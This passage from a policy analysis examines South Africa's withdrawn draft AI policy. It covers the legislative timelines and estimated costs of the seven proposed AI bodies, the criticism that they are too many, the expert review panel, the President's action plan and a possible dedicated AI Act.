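The communications minister could have introduced a bill to create the Superfund, but a levy to finance it would have needed a separate bill from the finance minister. Under the Constitution, a bill that imposes a national levy is a "money bill", which only the finance minister may introduce and which may not deal with unrelated matters. For this reason, Parliament passed the levies for the financial regulators in a separate Act in 2022.

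These steps can be slow, as they were for the Information Regulator. The government introduced the bill that became POPIA in August 2009, and Parliament passed it four years later. The regulator did not get its enforcement powers until July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply, so full enforcement began almost 12 years after the bill was introduced.

The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) was set up much faster. It opened in April 2018, two years and five months after the finance minister introduced its bill in October 2015. But it replaced an existing regulator, the Financial Services Board, and took over its staff and offices. The Treasury had also published the policy behind the FSCA in 2011.

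If the communications department had finished its AI policy in late 2026 and introduced a bill for the Authority in January 2028, the Authority would have opened in June 2030 at the FSCA's pace. At the Information Regulator's pace, it would have gained its enforcement powers in December 2038. The national election due in 2029 could have delayed the bill further, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary term unless the new National Assembly revives them.

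The bodies that could have started without an Act, such as the Commission and the Safety Institute, might have met the 2027/28 target. The department put all seven bodies on the same timetable, although the Authority, the Ombudsperson and the Superfund would have taken longest.

### What the bodies might have cost

The department did not estimate the cost of any of the seven bodies it proposed, although in section 10 it asked every sector to set measurable targets and assign them to responsible institutions, "with a linked budget".

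The cost of the proposed institutions can be roughly estimated from the budgets of existing bodies. The Information Regulator has roughly 100 staff and a budget of about R1.4 million per staff member, including rent and other running costs. Among larger bodies, ICASA has received roughly R500 million a year from Parliament in recent years, and the Public Protector somewhat less than R400 million.

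The staff numbers below are invented. Each cost is the number of staff multiplied by R1.4 million, and on that basis the larger version of the Authority would cost about as much as ICASA.

| Body | Staff, small version | Cost a year | Staff, large version | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 20 | R28 million | 50 | R70 million |
| Ethics Board | 10 | R14 million | 30 | R42 million |
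| Authority | 100 | R140 million | 350 | R490 million |
| Ombudsperson | 30 | R42 million | 100 | R140 million |
| Safety Institute | 20 | R28 million | 60 | R84 million |
| Monitoring centre | 20 | R28 million | 100 | R140 million |
| Total | 200 | R280 million | 690 | R966 million |

The small version would cost twice as much as the Information Regulator, and the large version almost seven times as much. The Authority accounts for about half the total in both. The table leaves out the Superfund, whose cost would depend mostly on its claims. It also leaves out computing power for the Safety Institute and the software and data links for the monitoring centre, which could easily cost more than the salaries. The estimate for the Authority is probably low too, since engineers who can audit AI systems tend to earn more than most public servants.

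R280 million is a lot for the department but only about 0.01 per cent of a national budget of more than R2 trillion, so Cabinet could have paid for the small version if it had wanted it. It would have been harder to find the 200 staff, a number equal to about two-thirds of the department's own workforce.

### Were seven bodies too many?

Duncan McLeod of TechCentral called the draft "a bureaucrat's dream" on the day it appeared. He objected mainly that the state struggles to resource its existing institutions. Similarly, Burger-Smidt warned about fragmented regulation, and Michalsons reported concerns about scarce AI skills.

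The draft partly supports McLeod's argument. In section 9.4.1.1, the department described the environment as "resource-constrained" and gave this as a reason for setting broad limits on AI use. In section 9.1.1.1, it called for reviewing the mandate of the country's existing AI institute, which the government had launched with two universities in 2022, and for giving it enough money and staff to do its work. If that training and research institute still needed a clearer mandate and more money after four years, the department should have explained how the seven proposed institutions would avoid the same problems.

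At a hearing in May on the fake references, MPs asked Malatsi whether the government had the capability to lead policy on a technology that changes so quickly. "The truth of the matter is we don't," he replied, according to Moonstone. A department that cannot write an AI policy without outside help would find it hard to staff a regulator, a safety institute and a monitoring centre at about the same time.

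The department could respond to the criticism by saying that the text was never final, as the explanatory note made clear. Malatsi also told MPs that he had meant it as a starting point for public input, TechCentral (2026) reports. This defence is less convincing for the institutions, because the department wrote in section 4.7 that three of them "will be established".

The other answer was that the Commission could have housed some of the bodies, but shared offices would not have saved much. About 77 per cent of the Information Regulator's budget goes on pay. If the six bodies in the table spent the same share on pay, the small version would have about R64 million in other costs. Halving those would save R32 million, or 11 per cent of the total.

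Merging the organisations themselves would save more. A separate public entity needs its own chief executive and someone to run its finances, and it must produce plans, annual reports and accounts. In an Ethics Board with ten employees, this work could take up half the staff. The Board and the Safety Institute were the best candidates for merging into a larger body, because both would have been small and, if they had kept to advice, neither would have made decisions about individual companies.

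The Authority and the Ombudsperson had a better case for separate leadership, but neither necessarily had to be a new organisation. The Information Regulator could have handled the complaints if it had more staff and a wider mandate. The critics were therefore right about the number of organisations, but their argument does not establish how many of the functions South Africa needs.

### The expert panel and the new timetable

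After withdrawing the draft, Malatsi appointed a seven-member National AI Expert Review Panel to help repair it. The panel's chair, Benjamin Rosman, heads a machine intelligence institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. Moonstone reports that the members are unpaid and had to declare any conflicts of interest.

The panel reviews the department's policy positions, checks the evidence and references, and recommends changes in writing. The department still drafts the policy, so it can reject the panel's advice on the institutions or anything else. This keeps the decision with the government, which is accountable to Parliament, but it also leaves the redraft to the department whose checks failed the first time.

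The timetable slipped within five months.

| Step | Plan in May 2026 | Plan by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the new policy | August to September 2026 | The team had a deadline of 30 November |
| Take it to Cabinet | November to December 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Publish it for comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet approves it, so not before March 2027 |

In May the department still hoped to finish the policy by the end of the financial year, ITWeb reported. That was already optimistic, because a 60-day comment period starting in mid-January would have left officials about two weeks to read the submissions, revise the text and return to Cabinet.

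Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising only to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. The later dates in the table come from van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, and from Whitehead. The delay may be worthwhile if officials use it to cost the institutions and decide their legal form, but if they only check references, the next draft will have the same weaknesses.

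The redraft will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, so the public cannot yet see which of the seven bodies it keeps. In May, Malatsi told MPs that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge, which suggests he did not think it needed a complete rethink. But he had announced the withdrawal only 16 days after publication, before most organisations would have finished their submissions, so the lack of challenge is weak evidence that people accepted the proposals.

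### The President's action plan

A second plan may be published before the new policy. In November, after a week in Silicon Valley, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave the government 90 days to write an AI action plan with four immediate priorities (Mzekandaba, 2026, *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*). The plan would be due in the second half of February 2027, shortly before the draft policy is supposed to reach Cabinet.

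The action plan could help by setting a deadline for a few tasks. It could also repeat the old problem of separate parts of government planning for AI at the same time. If the action plan gives a job to an existing agency in February and the draft policy gives it to a new commission in March, Cabinet will have to choose between the two bodies.

Ntshavheni, who was with the President in California, said that the country was not starting from scratch. SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) quotes her as adding, "The President said that we already have the institutions". She gave the AI institute launched in 2022 as an example. Her remark suggests that the Presidency would rather strengthen existing organisations than announce new ones, at least for research and skills. She was talking about research and development, so the remark does not mean that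 Ramaphosa has rejected an AI regulator or an ombud.

### Parliament and a dedicated AI Act

Before the May hearing, South Africa's Parliament announced that its communications committee wanted the department to explain how it would develop a "credible and consultative" policy framework. Six months later, the officials working on the new draft said they had no mandate to brief the committee.

Governments often keep a text confidential until Cabinet has seen it, so the officials may have had good reason not to discuss its contents. But they could still have described the panel's progress or the remaining steps. MPs learned about the fake references only after the draft was in the Gazette, and another late surprise would be harder to excuse.

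*SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (TechCentral and Whitehead, 2026) reports that the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the same meeting. The committee's interest makes the idea harder to dismiss than when Webber Wentzel called it unlikely, though it does not make such an Act imminent.

An Act could provide the legal powers that the policy could not. Parliament could give those powers to existing regulators without creating any new bodies.

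The Constitution allows a committee of the National Assembly to introduce its own bill without waiting for the department, though the bill could not impose a levy for a compensation fund. Starting with a bill would force MPs to settle questions that the department postponed, such as who may demand a company's records and who hears an appeal. But the committee has far fewer researchers and legal drafters than the executive, and it would still need officials to estimate the costs and explain how the new law would fit with the work of other departments.
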